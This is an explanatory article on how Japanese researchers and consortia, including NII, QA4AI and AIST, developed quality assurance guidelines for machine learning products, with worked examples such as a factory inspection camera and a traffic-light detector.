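# National Institute of Informatics researchers and Japan's machine learning quality assurance guidelines

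## Why machine learning needed new quality methods, and the community NII helped start

Since 2018, engineers and researchers in Japan have written voluntary guidelines for assuring the quality of products built with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from example data. Quality assurance is the planned work that gives developers, customers and regulators grounds to trust a product. The two most important guidelines come from QA4AI, a consortium founded in 2018, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute that began its own project the same year. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo is another public research institute, which also runs the data network connecting Japan's universities. Its researchers helped start the professional community behind this work, co-wrote the QA4AI guidelines and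 led research on repairing faulty models.

The best known of these researchers is Fuyuki Ishikawa, a professor of software engineering who led a national project, now complete, on engineering methods for machine learning. According to *Web Site of Fuyuki Ishikawa & Ishikawa Lab*, the lab works on the dependability of machine learning systems and of software-controlled machines such as self-driving cars. It mainly uses automated test generation and formal methods (mathematical techniques for showing that a design meets its requirements). Both start from a statement of what the software should do, which machine learning systems usually lack.

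### Software without a specification

Ishikawa explained the difficulty in *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), an interview in the institute's magazine, NII Today. Conventional development is deductive, meaning that people work out rules from the system's purpose and program them. In machine learning, development is inductive because people supply data and training produces the rules. The developer of a tax program can point to the lines of code that implement a given tax rule. A pedestrian detector instead depends on a very large set of numbers that training produced from images and no one wrote, so its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

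Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka, a colleague at NII, explained in a 2018 poster on the evolution of software engineering for machine learning, *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化*, that two habits of ordinary testing break down for such systems. A tester normally decides what output each input should give, runs the program and marks a pass or a fail. Software engineers call the source of that expected answer a test oracle. For a recommendation or a forecast there may be no oracle, because nobody can say what the right output is, and this is known as the test oracle problem. A coding mistake in the training program can also go unnoticed because the model's answers still look plausible.

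The other habit is to sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program treats alike, and to test only a few from each. If a tax program is right for one income in a band, it is very probably right for the rest of the band. But a neural network can give different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, so a pass on one is weak evidence that it will pass on the other. There were famous cases of this by 2018. In one, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon. In another, a few black marks on a stop sign caused a network to classify it as a speed limit sign.

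Ishikawa and Yoshioka suggested metamorphic testing as a partial workaround for the missing oracle, when a tester cannot judge whether the model's output *f*(*x*) is right for an input *x*. The tester picks a transformation *T* of the input that has a known effect *M* on the correct output, and checks whether *f*(*T*(*x*)) equals *M*(*f*(*x*)). For instance, slightly brightening a photograph should not change its label, so *M* changes nothing and the two outputs should match. A mismatch exposes a fault even if nobody knows the right answer, but a match is weaker evidence because the model can make the same mistake both times.

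Trained models are also hard to change safely. A programmer can often fix one function without affecting the others, but everything in a neural network shares the same parameters. In a 2014 paper on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote that "changing anything changes everything", because if one input signal shifts, retraining can alter the weight on all the others. A 2019 NII poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, illustrated the effect. Expanding the training data raised a model's overall accuracy from 78% to 82%, but breaking down the results by attributes such as "red cars" showed that the model's weak areas had moved and multiplied.

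### Contracts, trials and liability

Many of Ishikawa's concerns in 2018 were commercial. A developer and client can discuss the value of a system that calculates taxes or stores employee records, work out its cost and sign a contract. But nobody knows how accurate a machine learning system will be until it is built, so the two sides cannot agree in advance on what the client is buying.

Companies tried to manage this with a proof of concept (PoC), a trial build that tests feasibility before full development. Ishikawa told NII Today that PoCs caused their own problems. Some teams put too much effort into them, and clients could later complain that the accuracy was inadequate, although no inductive method can guarantee answers that are always correct. A system that does well on trial data may also do badly on real data, so some of the engineers' worries began after the PoC had succeeded. Ishikawa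 wanted better tools for discussions with clients, and wider acceptance among users and funders that machine learning makes mistakes. Ishikawa feared that without this acceptance, the first accidents would lead to overreaction and excessive regulation. Ishikawa also advised mixing the two kinds of development and keeping the most critical parts under explicit rules.

Besides the contract, manufacturers had to consider product liability. In the same issue, Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, explained that Japan's product liability law covers manufactured objects. It doesn't cover software on its own, but embedded software can make an object defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety it ordinarily should provide, and Kozuka thought people still had to discuss what this meant for tools containing AI. He thought safeguards that keep people from harm would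 be enough, since no manufactured product has ever been perfect. Manufacturers still had no agreed list of the steps they should take. Ishikawa described the same problem for engineers. Conventional software had standards that let developers be confident they had done a good job, but for machine learning these were "up in the air".

### The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group

In January 2018, Ishikawa and Yoshioka ran a session at a workshop of the Information Processing Society of Japan with Hiroshi Maruyama, of the AI company Preferred Networks, and Takeo Imai. In their abstract, *機械学習工学* (Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues, 2018), they wrote that traditional software engineering had barely worked at all for machine learning and that development teams were relying on trial and error. They called for a new discipline, "machine learning engineering".

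The Special Interest Group on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE) began work that year within another learned society, the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology. NII Today's *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), the Japanese edition of the magazine issue with Ishikawa's interview, lists Ishikawa as the group's chair. Ishikawa expected most participants to be engineers and researchers from companies. The group held regular workshops for them, as well as a large symposium in May 2018 and joint events with other societies.

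Its leading members soon wrote a special issue of the Information Processing Society's magazine. In their introduction, *編集にあたって*, Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) compared the situation with the software crisis of half a century earlier, when projects ran over budget and missed deadlines, and much of the finished software was poor. Engineers had overcome that crisis by developing methods for requirements, programming, project management and verification, and the editors thought machine learning engineers could do the same. The parallel is encouraging but loose, because many of the older methods involve writing down precisely what a program must do, a step that inductive development leaves out.

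The group also looked abroad, chiefly to SEMLA, a similar initiative in Montreal. Its first international workshop, held in Nara in December 2018, accepted two of the three papers submitted and included problem statements from people at Fujitsu, Hitachi and Preferred Networks. Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues reported in *Summary of iMLSE-18* that participants had to begin by comparing their understandings of the field and did not agree even on how it differed from classical software engineering. Yoshioka also headed QAML, a research project that a national science agency funded from 2018. It brought together 16 academics and 18 people from industry, and its member companies included Denso, Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu's laboratories.

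MLSE has since moved towards the daily running of systems, and its leadership has passed from NII to industry. Members set up a working group on machine learning operations at the 2022 summer camp, as Asei Sugiyama recounts in *MLOps の処方箋ができるまで* (2024). They wanted to collect and share what individual workplaces were doing, more than to build a precise theory. Kobayashi and Imai (2022) shared news of a mentoring scheme for people who wanted to submit papers to international conferences. JSSST's list of its groups, *各研究会の紹介*, named Imai, by then at the company Idein, as MLSE's chair in late 2025. By May 2026 the chair was Sugiyama, of the AI testing company Citadel AI, according to the speaker's introduction in Sugiyama (2026), *MLOps に至るまで*.

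A newer working group deals with operating generative AI. Sugiyama, one of its members, described current practice in a talk at an AIST event in September 2025, *生成AI活用の実践解説 (速報版)*. Teams build a convincing demonstration but then find it extremely hard to put the system into production, because they cannot evaluate or assure its quality. Sugiyama called this "demo hell" in the slides. Ishikawa had described a similar problem with PoCs seven years earlier. Sugiyama's remedy is repeated evaluation, because experts often cannot say beforehand what a good answer looks like, and their criteria shift as they read outputs. The team adds each expert review to a set of evaluation data, which it uses much as programmers use unit tests. Sugiyama also recommended limiting the service to uses that the team has judged safe. One example was an online pharmacy that sorts customers' enquiries with rules and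 a language model, and sends only the safe kinds to the automated workflow.

### What engineers reported in 2018

In June and July 2018 the group surveyed practitioners through a web form. It sent the invitation to its own community, software engineering meetings, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, data scientists' mailing lists and social media, and received 278 valid answers. Ishikawa and Yoshioka published the analysis in 2019 as *How Do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?*

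The form listed eight tasks: making decisions with customers, handling training data, architecture design, testing and quality assurance, operation, debugging, updating and project management. For each one, respondents could answer that existing ways of thinking hardly worked any more and engineers needed fundamentally different ones, that the old thinking still applied but the tools were immature, that it still applied and specialised tools were already usable, or that the usual methods would do. More than 40% said that existing approaches did not work for testing and quality assurance, and Ishikawa later cited this result as grounds for new quality concepts.

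Respondents also named the quality properties that had mattered in their projects and those they expected to matter in future ones. Ishikawa and colleagues reported these shares:

| Quality property | Mattered in past projects | Expected to matter in future |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing, explainable output | 71% | 64.7% |
| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6% | 39% |
| Appeal, interest and variety of output | 29% | 32% |
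| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

Few of these engineers had worked on projects where safety or security was a main concern, but many more expected to. The largest rise was in maintenance, which fits a field where many systems had not been in service long.

The sample was self-selected, and the invitation went largely to people already interested in the subject. About 31% of respondents worked in manufacturing and 46% in software or information services. While 34% did research and development, only 2% worked in quality management or assurance. The survey results are best read as a record of what Japanese developers felt in mid-2018, years before generative AI changed their work. Interviews in February 2019 with two vendors and two client companies gave similar results. Each firm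 was judging the quality of data and models case by case and needed general criteria. They also lacked guidance on what records to keep so that another team could take over a trained model.

### Where the SQuaRE standards do not fit

General criteria for software quality already existed in the ISO/IEC 25000 series of international standards, known as SQuaRE, which arranges quality as a tree. For example, reliability is one characteristic of a product, maturity is part of reliability, and one measure of maturity is the mean time between failures (operating time divided by the number of failures). Hiroshi Kuwajima, an engineer at the car-parts maker Denso, and Ishikawa reviewed the measures to find those that don't make sense for machine learning. Their 2019 paper, *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed eight changes to existing characteristics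 and four additions.

The most basic change is in how functions are counted. SQuaRE measures functional completeness by comparing the number of missing functions with the number specified. A pedestrian detector has in effect one large, loosely defined function, "detect pedestrians", which can't be counted as simply present or missing. Kuwajima and Ishikawa therefore proposed splitting the data set into parts that are meaningful in the application, such as types of pedestrian in types of weather, and evaluating each part as a function. Because the model will be right on some images and wrong on others even within one part, they wanted each measurement to include an indication of its uncertainty.

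Domain experts have to choose a new split for each application, and the number of parts grows quickly. Five types of pedestrian, four kinds of weather and two light levels make 40 parts, some of which will contain few images.

Another measure that fails for neural networks is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program to indicate how hard it will be to maintain. A neural network has a single path, so every network gets the same score. The two authors suggested measuring a network's size, for example in parameters or arithmetic operations, and separately measuring how erratically it behaves.

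They based their additions on a comparison of SQuaRE with the European Commission's ethics guidelines of April 2019. SQuaRE did not cover risks to human autonomy or risks from unfair bias and, to their surprise, had no specific items for privacy. They also wanted to widen "usability" into "collaboratability", because people now supervise autonomous systems as well as giving them commands.

This work was conceptual, and the authors did not test it on a product. They intended it to help practitioners who could not wait for the slow revision of the standards. They reported that no technique yet existed for measuring some properties, such as whether an engineer can change one learned component without disturbing the rest. Kuwajima pursued the question in *Engineering Problems in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), which identified the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness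 as the two features of machine learning that most undermine conventional quality models.

### Nakajima's case for outside evaluation

Shin Nakajima, another NII professor, wanted independent checks, whereas Ishikawa wanted engineers and their clients to understand each other better.

In an interview in NII Today, Nakajima divided the quality of machine learning software into three kinds. Product quality is the reliability of the programs, including their freedom from bugs. Service quality is whether the model's results meet expectations. Platform quality, which Nakajima emphasized, is how well tools and people handle the repeated work of noticing cases the model wasn't trained for, choosing a response and carrying it out. For example, if a program that has learned to read handwritten numerals receives a Chinese one, the developers can retrain it with Chinese numerals or restrict its use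 to the numerals it has learned.

Restricting use is difficult. If a carmaker excludes road signs with black graffiti and its car then misreads a sign that rain has streaked with dirt, it is unclear whether the maker or the user is to blame. Nakajima therefore proposed classifying applications by whether the incoming data are predictable, whether a machine or only a person can judge the results, and how serious a failure would be. Society should start with uses where failure hardly matters, such as choosing advertisements. Where lives are at stake, machine learning should only support human decisions. Nakajima also left open whether some systems should be built at all, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that some should not.

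For the rest, Nakajima called for an independent body to evaluate and accredit AI systems. It would test their resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, clarify the conditions of use and establish who is responsible for a failure. Nakajima also wanted accident reports shared internationally, as in aviation. In the same issue, Kozuka warned that any agreed procedures could stifle competition, though they might settle questions of liability.

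A year later, Nakajima and three AIST researchers had drafted what such a body might check, with partial funding from NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial technology. *機械学習ソフトウェアの品質評価* (Nakajima, 2019) set out five assurance levels modelled on ISO/IEC 15408, the standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The scheme grades 22 items, grouped under the three kinds of quality, and the requirements increase with each level. For example, checks for outliers in the data apply at every level, while resistance to adversarial inputs is required only from the fourth. A supplier would choose a level and a neutral third party would certify it, giving the user the level of assurance that had been paid for.

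## The QA4AI consortium's guidelines

Nakajima's assurance levels depended on an outside body to certify them. The Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based Products and Services (QA4AI) had already started on a looser collection of advice that engineers write for one another. Practitioners and academics founded the consortium in April 2018 because companies were already building products with machine learning, but industry had no clear answer on how to manage the risks. Takahiro Toku of Mitsubishi Electric, who helps run the consortium, gave this reason in a keynote to software testers, *QA for the Better* (2025).

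The consortium published its first guideline in May 2019. Its vice-chair, Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi, described it in the panel talk *ポジショントーク* (2023) as Japan's first guideline on the quality of AI products. AIST's timeline (2025) places it 13 months before AIST's own guideline.

Ogawa wanted to keep customers from expecting too much and being disappointed, and from being so anxious that they never use AI. In this view, risk cannot fall to zero. A product carries the risks of conventional software plus those that machine learning adds, and the total has to stay well below what society will accept. Society may accept somewhat more risk where machine learning brings an extra benefit.

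### Volunteers and authors

QA4AI is not a legal entity. Its public list in August 2023 had 78 individuals and three organisations. Ogawa described the work as voluntary and driven by the participants' needs and interests. They join by invitation and contribute as much as they can. Working groups, one for each type of product, collect cases, sort out the problems and write their own chapters. Toku described a cycle in which members try something at work, share what went wrong, analyse it, debate the best practice and write it into the guideline. Anyone may reuse the guideline under a Creative Commons licence. Ogawa, who also sits on AIST's committee, called QA4AI's guideline "grass roots" and AIST's a "big tree" in *AI品質『マネジメント』への期待* (2024).

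Yasuharu Nishi, a software testing academic, co-wrote all three main papers about the guideline. The software conference PNSQC introduced him as a researcher at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and president of ASTER, Japan's industry-wide software testing association. Ogawa and Toku come from industry. Toku worked for a maker of factory control equipment in the consortium's early years.

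Ishikawa's contribution is harder to isolate. Ishikawa and Yoshioka listed QA4AI among their community activities on their 2018 poster, so Ishikawa took part from the first year. Ishikawa is also the first author of the conference paper that presented the guideline abroad, *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence* (Ishikawa, Masuda and colleagues, 2020), but this is weak evidence of a leading role because the paper lists its eleven authors almost alphabetically. The longer journal version, by Fujii, Hamada and colleagues (2020), uses strict alphabetical order and lists Ishikawa third.

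*QA4AI Guideline for Quality Assurance of AI Systems* (2022), an explanatory article for control engineers, is a better indication of Ishikawa's role. It has only three authors: Ishikawa, Ogawa and Nishi. Their order matches the Japanese syllabary, so it also doesn't indicate their roles. Ishikawa co-wrote the guideline and was one of the few people who explained it to the profession, but this does not show that Ishikawa or NII led the writing.

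### Five axes and a factory camera

The general part of the guideline has five axes, each with a checklist. A team scores its product on the items and plots the scores on a chart, as Kazuo Ishii explained in a 2023 book review for the Information Processing Society's magazine. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) reports 49 items in total. NEC engineers Komiyama and Mukaiyama (2022) compared the items in the July 2022 edition with the SQuaRE standards in *SQuaRE 品質モデルの AI へのマッピング*.

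To illustrate the axes, suppose a factory makes 10,000 metal brackets a day, of which 50 are defective. A camera photographs each bracket, and a trained model passes or rejects it.

**Data Integrity** covers whether there is enough training data, whether it fits the requirements and the law, and whether the validation data, which the team holds back to check the model, are independent of it. It also covers whether the program that processes the data is correct. At the factory, 50 defects a day soon provide plenty of examples, but one type of crack may appear only once a week, which gives the team about 26 examples after six months. The team also has to keep all the photographs of one bracket in either the training data or the validation data. Otherwise the model is checked on near copies of its training data, and its score comes out too high.

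**Model Robustness** covers whether the trained model is accurate enough and stays accurate on new inputs and under small disturbances. It also covers whether the validation data are varied, and whether the team checks each update properly and has planned for the model going out of date. Suppose the camera catches 48 of the 50 defective brackets and wrongly rejects 100 good ones. It then classifies 9,898 of the 10,000 brackets correctly, or 99.0%. A camera that passed every bracket would score 99.5% but catch no defects, so the team has to choose measures that separate missed defects from false alarms.

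**System Quality** concerns whether the whole product delivers something of value, whether the team can prevent accidents and limit the harm from those that happen, whether it has chosen sensible units to evaluate, and whether it can satisfy the people affected that the system is sound. The factory's system includes the lighting, the arm that removes rejected brackets and the worker who checks them again. An accurate model doesn't help if the arm pushes the wrong bracket off the belt. The two missed defects matter little if the brackets hold up shelves and a later load test would catch the bad ones, but they matter a great deal if the brackets go into brakes with no later test.

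**Process Agility** is how quickly the team can collect data, analyse a problem, recover from it and release an improvement. It also covers whether the team has automated enough of the work and keeps track of versions. Suppose a new supplier's steel is shinier, and false alarms jump from 100 a day to 1,000. A team with good records can go back to an earlier setting that afternoon, then photograph the new brackets and release a retrained model within days. A team that doesn't know which data produced which model may need weeks.

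**Customer Expectation** is about the people who commission and use the product. It covers how much they expect, how well they understand the technology, whether they need the product to conform to a standard, and how good their relationship with the developers is. Toku also includes how far customers expect the developers to explain errors and trace causes, and whether customers will cooperate once the system is running. A factory manager who hears "99% accurate" may believe that the camera lets hardly any defective brackets through, when it misses one in 25 of them.

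The last axis overlaps with the contract problem that Ishikawa raised in 2018. The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) thought this problem needed separate treatment. Its handbook for startups and their business clients notes that the QA4AI and AIST guidelines both deal with the quality that a finished product delivers to its final users (JDLA, 2021). A startup that supplies only the model has to settle what it will promise before the product exists. The handbook therefore separates quality during development from quality in use, and covers seven types of product, starting with the inspection of defective goods.

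### Why the axes need balance

A high score on four of the axes is a good sign about the product or the team, but a high score on Customer Expectation means that the other four must meet a higher demand. Komiyama and Mukaiyama pointed out that SQuaRE treats stakeholders' needs as an input from which engineers derive quality requirements, not as a quality. They thought QA4AI had good reason to add Customer Expectation, given how hard it is to agree on quality in advance. They explained Process Agility similarly, saying that accuracy tends to decline as conditions change, so the team has to keep improving the system after release.

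The Customer Expectation axis, however, covers both a customer's understanding and cooperation, which make the work easier, and the expectation of perfection, which makes it harder. A single score can hide which of the two a team is dealing with.

The consortium recommends balancing the axes, and the factory example shows why a team should not simply maximize each one. Suppose a more cautious threshold catches 49 of the 50 defects instead of 48 but rejects 600 good brackets. Workers would have to recheck 649 brackets a day instead of 148 to catch one more defect. The extra work might be justified if the brackets are for brakes, but not if they are for shelves. Likewise, a much larger validation set gives better evidence about the model but slows down every release, including urgent ones.

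The same tension affects ethical qualities such as privacy, which are of little concern in the factory. Introducing a magazine issue on AI quality, Nakajima, Nakatani and Takizawa (2022) warned that techniques for making AI ethical are not always compatible with accuracy and robustness. A team may have to choose between protecting personal data and getting the best accuracy.

Toku's version of the chart has two levels, one for a beta release and one for a finished product. The team sets targets and improves the product on each axis step by step. This suits inductive development, but someone still has to set the two levels. For the factory camera, that decision depends on what the brackets are for.

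### Testing when nobody knows the answer

Metamorphic testing, which Ishikawa and Yoshioka had suggested for models without a test oracle, predates the current wave of AI and is useful for much other software. In *メタモルフィックテスティングの 2次元物理エンジンへの適用*, Takemura and Tsuchiya applied it to a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move and collide in a game or scientific simulation. Nobody knows in advance exactly where twenty tumbling blocks will come to rest. But if a tester moves the whole scene, including the floor, ten metres to the right, every block should come to rest ten metres further right, and the program has a fault if any block doesn't.

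The factory team can do the same with photographs that no one has labelled. It takes 1,000 of them, turns each by five degrees and runs the model on both versions. Turning the photograph does not change whether the bracket is defective, so the two results should agree. If they differ for 30 brackets, the model has made at least 30 mistakes, which the team has found without an inspector checking any parts.

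Someone who knows the product has to choose transformations that don't change the right answer. Mirroring an image is harmless for a symmetrical bracket, but it turns a correct right-handed screw thread into a wrong left-handed one. Darkening a photograph is safe only while any scratch remains visible. The method therefore replaces one kind of expert judgement with another that usually takes much less work.

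Nakajima and colleagues wrote that metamorphic testing had proved useful in the mid-2010s, when discussion centered on the lack of a test oracle, and that its success depends on generating variations that suit the problem. At NII, Nakajima combined the method with deliberately varied data sets to test machine learning programs. QA4AI now also proposes it for chatbots. A tester can rephrase a request ten ways and check that every response follows the required format, without needing to know the correct answer.

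### From smart speakers to chatbots

The five axes apply to any product, but best practices differ so much between products that QA4AI gives each domain its own chapter. In 2019 the guidelines covered four domains: voice interfaces, industrial processes, autonomous driving, and systems that generate content such as video. By July 2022 the consortium had added AI-OCR, the reading of drawings and printed or handwritten text. *Modeling Quality and Machine Learning Pipelines through Extended Feature Models* (2022) includes it among the domains. The consortium also added a chapter on explainability, the study of why a model gives a particular output, after the original four. This chapter is in the general part, next to a catalogue of techniques. The June 2023 edition had 298 pages.

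The voice interface chapter shows what the domain groups add to the guidelines. *Introduction of QA4AI guideline(VUI)* (Matsu, 2022), a slide introduction to the chapter, covers smart speakers, car navigation and household appliances. The same word sounds different depending on the speaker, the room and the distance from the microphone. The system also has to learn new words as they become popular, which is a matter of Process Agility. Because speaking is easy, people can set off functions by accident. A navigation system must also not distract a driver by giving too much information at the wrong moment. The voice interface group consulted lawyers on how to handle voice recordings and had them review the text.

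The chapter also has a five-level scale for grading responses:

1. The system runs the wrong function. Someone asks for music and gets a horoscope.
2. It runs the right function but does the wrong thing. Someone asks it to stop the music and it skips to the next track.
3. It does the right thing with the wrong content, such as a song by another singer.
4. The response is acceptable but not quite right. Someone asks for a song that suits summer and gets one that few people would call a summer song.
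5. The response is what the user meant.

According to Matsu, avoiding errors of the first three levels is the basic quality that users take for granted, but how much error a team can accept varies with the product. The scale is much more concrete than an instruction to check accuracy. Two testers could grade the same recordings with it and compare their results, though the company still has to set the pass mark.

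The guideline covered content generation from the start, years before generative AI became widely used. The consortium began work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in 2024. Toku said that people were still debating how to define AI in 2019, and that they now debate how to use it.

### Evaluating generative AI

In a 2025 keynote, Toku set out the consortium's evaluation items for conversational generative AI, which are labeled QC01 to QC05. The April 2025 edition of the guideline was current at the time.

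| Item | What the team evaluates | Benchmarks or methods |
|---|---|---|
| QC01-1 | Language tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions | GLUE, SuperGLUE |
| QC01-2 | Use of external tools: correct inputs, successful runs, completed tasks | Dedicated metrics |
| QC01-3 | Creativity and variety, for example when the model answers again | No established method |
| QC01-4 | Obedience to instructions on format and forbidden content | Metamorphic testing |
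| QC02-1 | Truthfulness about general knowledge, with no help in the prompt | TriviaQA, KoLA |
| QC02-2 | Truthfulness about knowledge supplied through the prompt or further training | None named |
| QC02-3 | Soundness of the evidence given with an answer | None named |
| QC03-1 | Fairness, such as bias about gender or race | StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BOLD |
| QC03-2 | Safety, meaning freedom from toxic or harmful answers | OLID, RealToxicityPrompts, HarmfulQ |
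| QC03-3 | Copyright, privacy and limits on use, for training data and outputs | None named |
| QC04 | Stable answers when the input changes slightly | AdvGLUE, ANLI |
| QC05 | Resistance to jailbreaks and other hostile prompts | Experiments with specific attacks |

The list separates failures that a user might treat as the same. If a company's chatbot misstates the refund policy, the model may have failed to use a document it was given (QC02-2) or relied on incorrect general knowledge (QC02-1), and these problems have different remedies.

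Toku discussed in more detail a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a company's documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. A poor search spoils the answer however good the model is. Toku listed measures from the RAGAS toolkit that score the two stages separately. Some measure whether the search found the information needed and left out irrelevant text, and another measures how closely the answer keeps to the retrieved text. A team can track these scores from one version to the next.

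### Criteria without pass marks

A team can go through all twelve items on the list and still not know whether its product is good enough. None of the items has a pass mark, one has no established method, and the team has to invent its own test for several others.

Some of the benchmarks the list names are poor tests of a current product. GLUE and SuperGLUE date from 2018 and 2019, and models had overtaken the human scores on both by early 2021. Almost any chatbot on sale today would do well on them, so they no longer help a team choose between two models. Both are also in English, as is CrowS-Pairs. Because CrowS-Pairs covers stereotypes in American society, a Japanese company can learn little from a good score on it about how its service treats Japanese customers.

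Asei Sugiyama, the MLSE chair, made a related criticism in a 2026 casebook from the AI Quality Management Initiative, an industry group linked to AIST. For demand forecasts or image classification, a team could use a measure of accuracy as its criterion, but the criteria for language models are usually vague. Sugiyama cites QA4AI's guideline as one of many documents that list criteria, and points out that these criteria include qualities such as ethics, which are extremely hard to quantify. A team can measure how accurately the factory camera detects cracked brackets, but it is harder to define criteria for a chatbot that advises the factory's staff on a dispute with their manager.

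Toku described the guideline as a collection of best practices, which tell engineers what problems others have met and how they dealt with them. The consortium never set out to supply thresholds. It can reasonably leave those to each company, because a single threshold would make little sense for both shelf brackets and brakes, and one set for chatbots in 2024 would probably be too low by now. That does not excuse an outdated benchmark, which the consortium could replace without setting a threshold.

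The consortium addresses that by revising the guideline, which Toku said it does at least once a year. SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び*, a set of slides from September 2025 by the company's quality assurance staff, links to the April 2025 edition. That is the latest confirmed edition, and it is unclear whether the volunteers produced another in 2026.

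## AIST's Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline and its successors

QA4AI leaves each company to decide what level of quality is sufficient. Yoshiki Seo, who launched AIST's project on machine learning quality, wanted to give companies more guidance. In *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて* (2025), Seo wrote that businesses cannot use AI without taking risks, so they need standards that amount to "do this much and you're OK". AIST's guideline approaches this with a set of levels, which require a team to do more to prevent failures that could cause more harm.

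### The committee and NII's part in it

According to Konishi, Oiwa and Seo's *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* (2022), AIST carried out a preliminary study in 2018, and NEDO then funded a full project from 2019 to 2023. A committee of experts from companies and universities drew up the guideline, and the first edition came out on 30 June 2020. The web page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists a second edition in July 2021, a third in August 2022 and a fourth on 12 December 2023. AIST's course notice *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (May 2026) mentions no later edition. The guideline's requirements apply only to companies that choose to adopt it.

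AIST and NII formed the guideline's committee, according to the forewords to the first and fourth editions. The member list in the second edition, published in English as AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), includes only one person from NII, the committee's chair Shin Nakajima, who is listed under both institutes. Nakajima also wrote most of the section on techniques for testing trained models. Yutaka Oiwa of AIST was responsible for the overall structure, writing and editing.

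Ishikawa is not on that list or the 2025 list. The 2025 list names Isao Echizen as the only NII member and puts Nakajima under AIST. By then the forewords named only AIST as the organiser. QA4AI was better represented in 2025, by both Ogawa and Toku.

### From quality in use to internal quality

The guideline describes quality at three levels of a product. **Quality in use** is what the whole system delivers to its users. **External quality** is what the machine learning component must achieve for the system to deliver it. **Internal quality** is what developers can inspect and improve while they build and run the component. In one of AIST's examples, a self-driving car should avoid collisions in all the conditions it is used in (quality in use). Its camera software must therefore recognise objects in any weather and at any hour (external quality), which requires training data that cover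 those conditions (internal quality).

A team decides what the machine learning component is responsible for, sets a level for each external quality, looks up what that level requires of each internal quality, and does the required work. The committee chose this indirect method because it thought external quality generally cannot be measured well as a number. A team that meets every internal requirement has good reason to expect a safe component, but it has not measured how safe the component is.

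The second edition has three external qualities:

- **Risk avoidance** means that the component rarely produces harmful outputs. It has seven levels, from failures that could affect many lives or the survival of a business down to slightly reduced profits. The top four correspond to levels in existing industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508. The committee added the other three for IT services and smart devices, whose risks the older standards put in a single "not applicable" class.
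- **AI performance** is how useful the component is on average, for example in forecasting a shop's sales. Its three levels express how firmly the team must meet its target. The team still chooses the target itself, since a sensible figure for one application would mean nothing in another.
- **Fairness** means that the component does not treat people differently because of factors that should not affect the decision, such as gender in a hiring score. It has its own scale. A strict requirement might be an algorithm that guarantees equal treatment, and a weaker one might only rule out intentional differences.

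The level for risk avoidance depends on both the possible harm and the rest of the system. Conventional software around the model can often catch a dangerous output, and the team considers this when setting requirements for the model.

The committee also limited what counts as fairness. If a safety device protects men better than women, AIST treats this as a failure of risk avoidance, not unfairness, and requires the device to be safe for everyone. A team that aimed only for equality could achieve it by making the device worse for men.

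AIST's *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026) lists five external qualities, including privacy and AI security, which the second edition had discussed separately. AIST had probably added these two by the fourth edition, since Namba, Okamoto and colleagues (2024) described an assessment sheet, based on the guideline, that already covered all five.

### The nine internal qualities

The table applies the second edition's internal qualities to software that recognises traffic lights.

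| Internal quality | What it means for a traffic-light detector |
|---|---|
| A-1 Sufficiency of problem domain analysis | The team has listed the situations the car will meet, such as different weather and times of day |
| A-2 Coverage for distinguished problem cases | It has decided which combinations of these need their own data |
| B-1 Coverage of datasets | Each of those combinations has enough images, and they don't all come from one city |
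| B-2 Uniformity of datasets | Situations are about as common in the data as on the road |
| B-3 Adequacy of data | The labels are right, and the images are recent and come from a reliable source |
| C-1 Correctness of trained models | The model gives the right answers on the data the team has collected |
| C-2 Stability of trained models | It also behaves as expected on other images, including noisy ones |
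| D-1 Reliability of underlying software systems | The programs that train and run the model work correctly |
| E-1 Maintainability of quality in operation | Quality holds up as roads and cameras change, and when the team updates the model |

The first edition had eight internal quality characteristics. In the second, the committee took the quality of individual data items out of "correctness" and expanded it into a separate characteristic, B-3. It also renamed some of the other characteristics, introduced the letter codes, and added chapters on fairness and security. The 2026 text keeps the same sequence from problem analysis to operation.

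### Coverage against uniformity

B-1 and B-2 often conflict. A small version of the traffic-light case shows why. Three colours, three kinds of weather (clear, rain and snow) and two times of day make 18 combinations, few enough to test them all. Real lists are much longer. AIST's sales-forecasting example has five types of day, five kinds of weather, seven times of day, four seasons, and a nearby event or none. That makes 1,400 combinations, though the text gives 700, and AIST expects about 10,000 in a real case.

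Teams therefore need a rule for covering fewer combinations, and AIST points them to the coverage criteria that software testers already use. A common one is to include every *pair* of values at least once. For the traffic lights, nine combinations are enough:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Day | Night | Day |
| **Rain** | Night | Day | Day |
| **Snow** | Day | Day | Night |

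Every colour appears in every kind of weather, and every colour and every kind of weather appears both by day and at night. But the set leaves out a red light on a snowy night. A detector could pass all nine tests and still fail there if its only weakness is the glare of a red lamp on falling snow in the dark. Because missing a red light is dangerous, the team should add that combination even though the pairwise rule doesn't require it.

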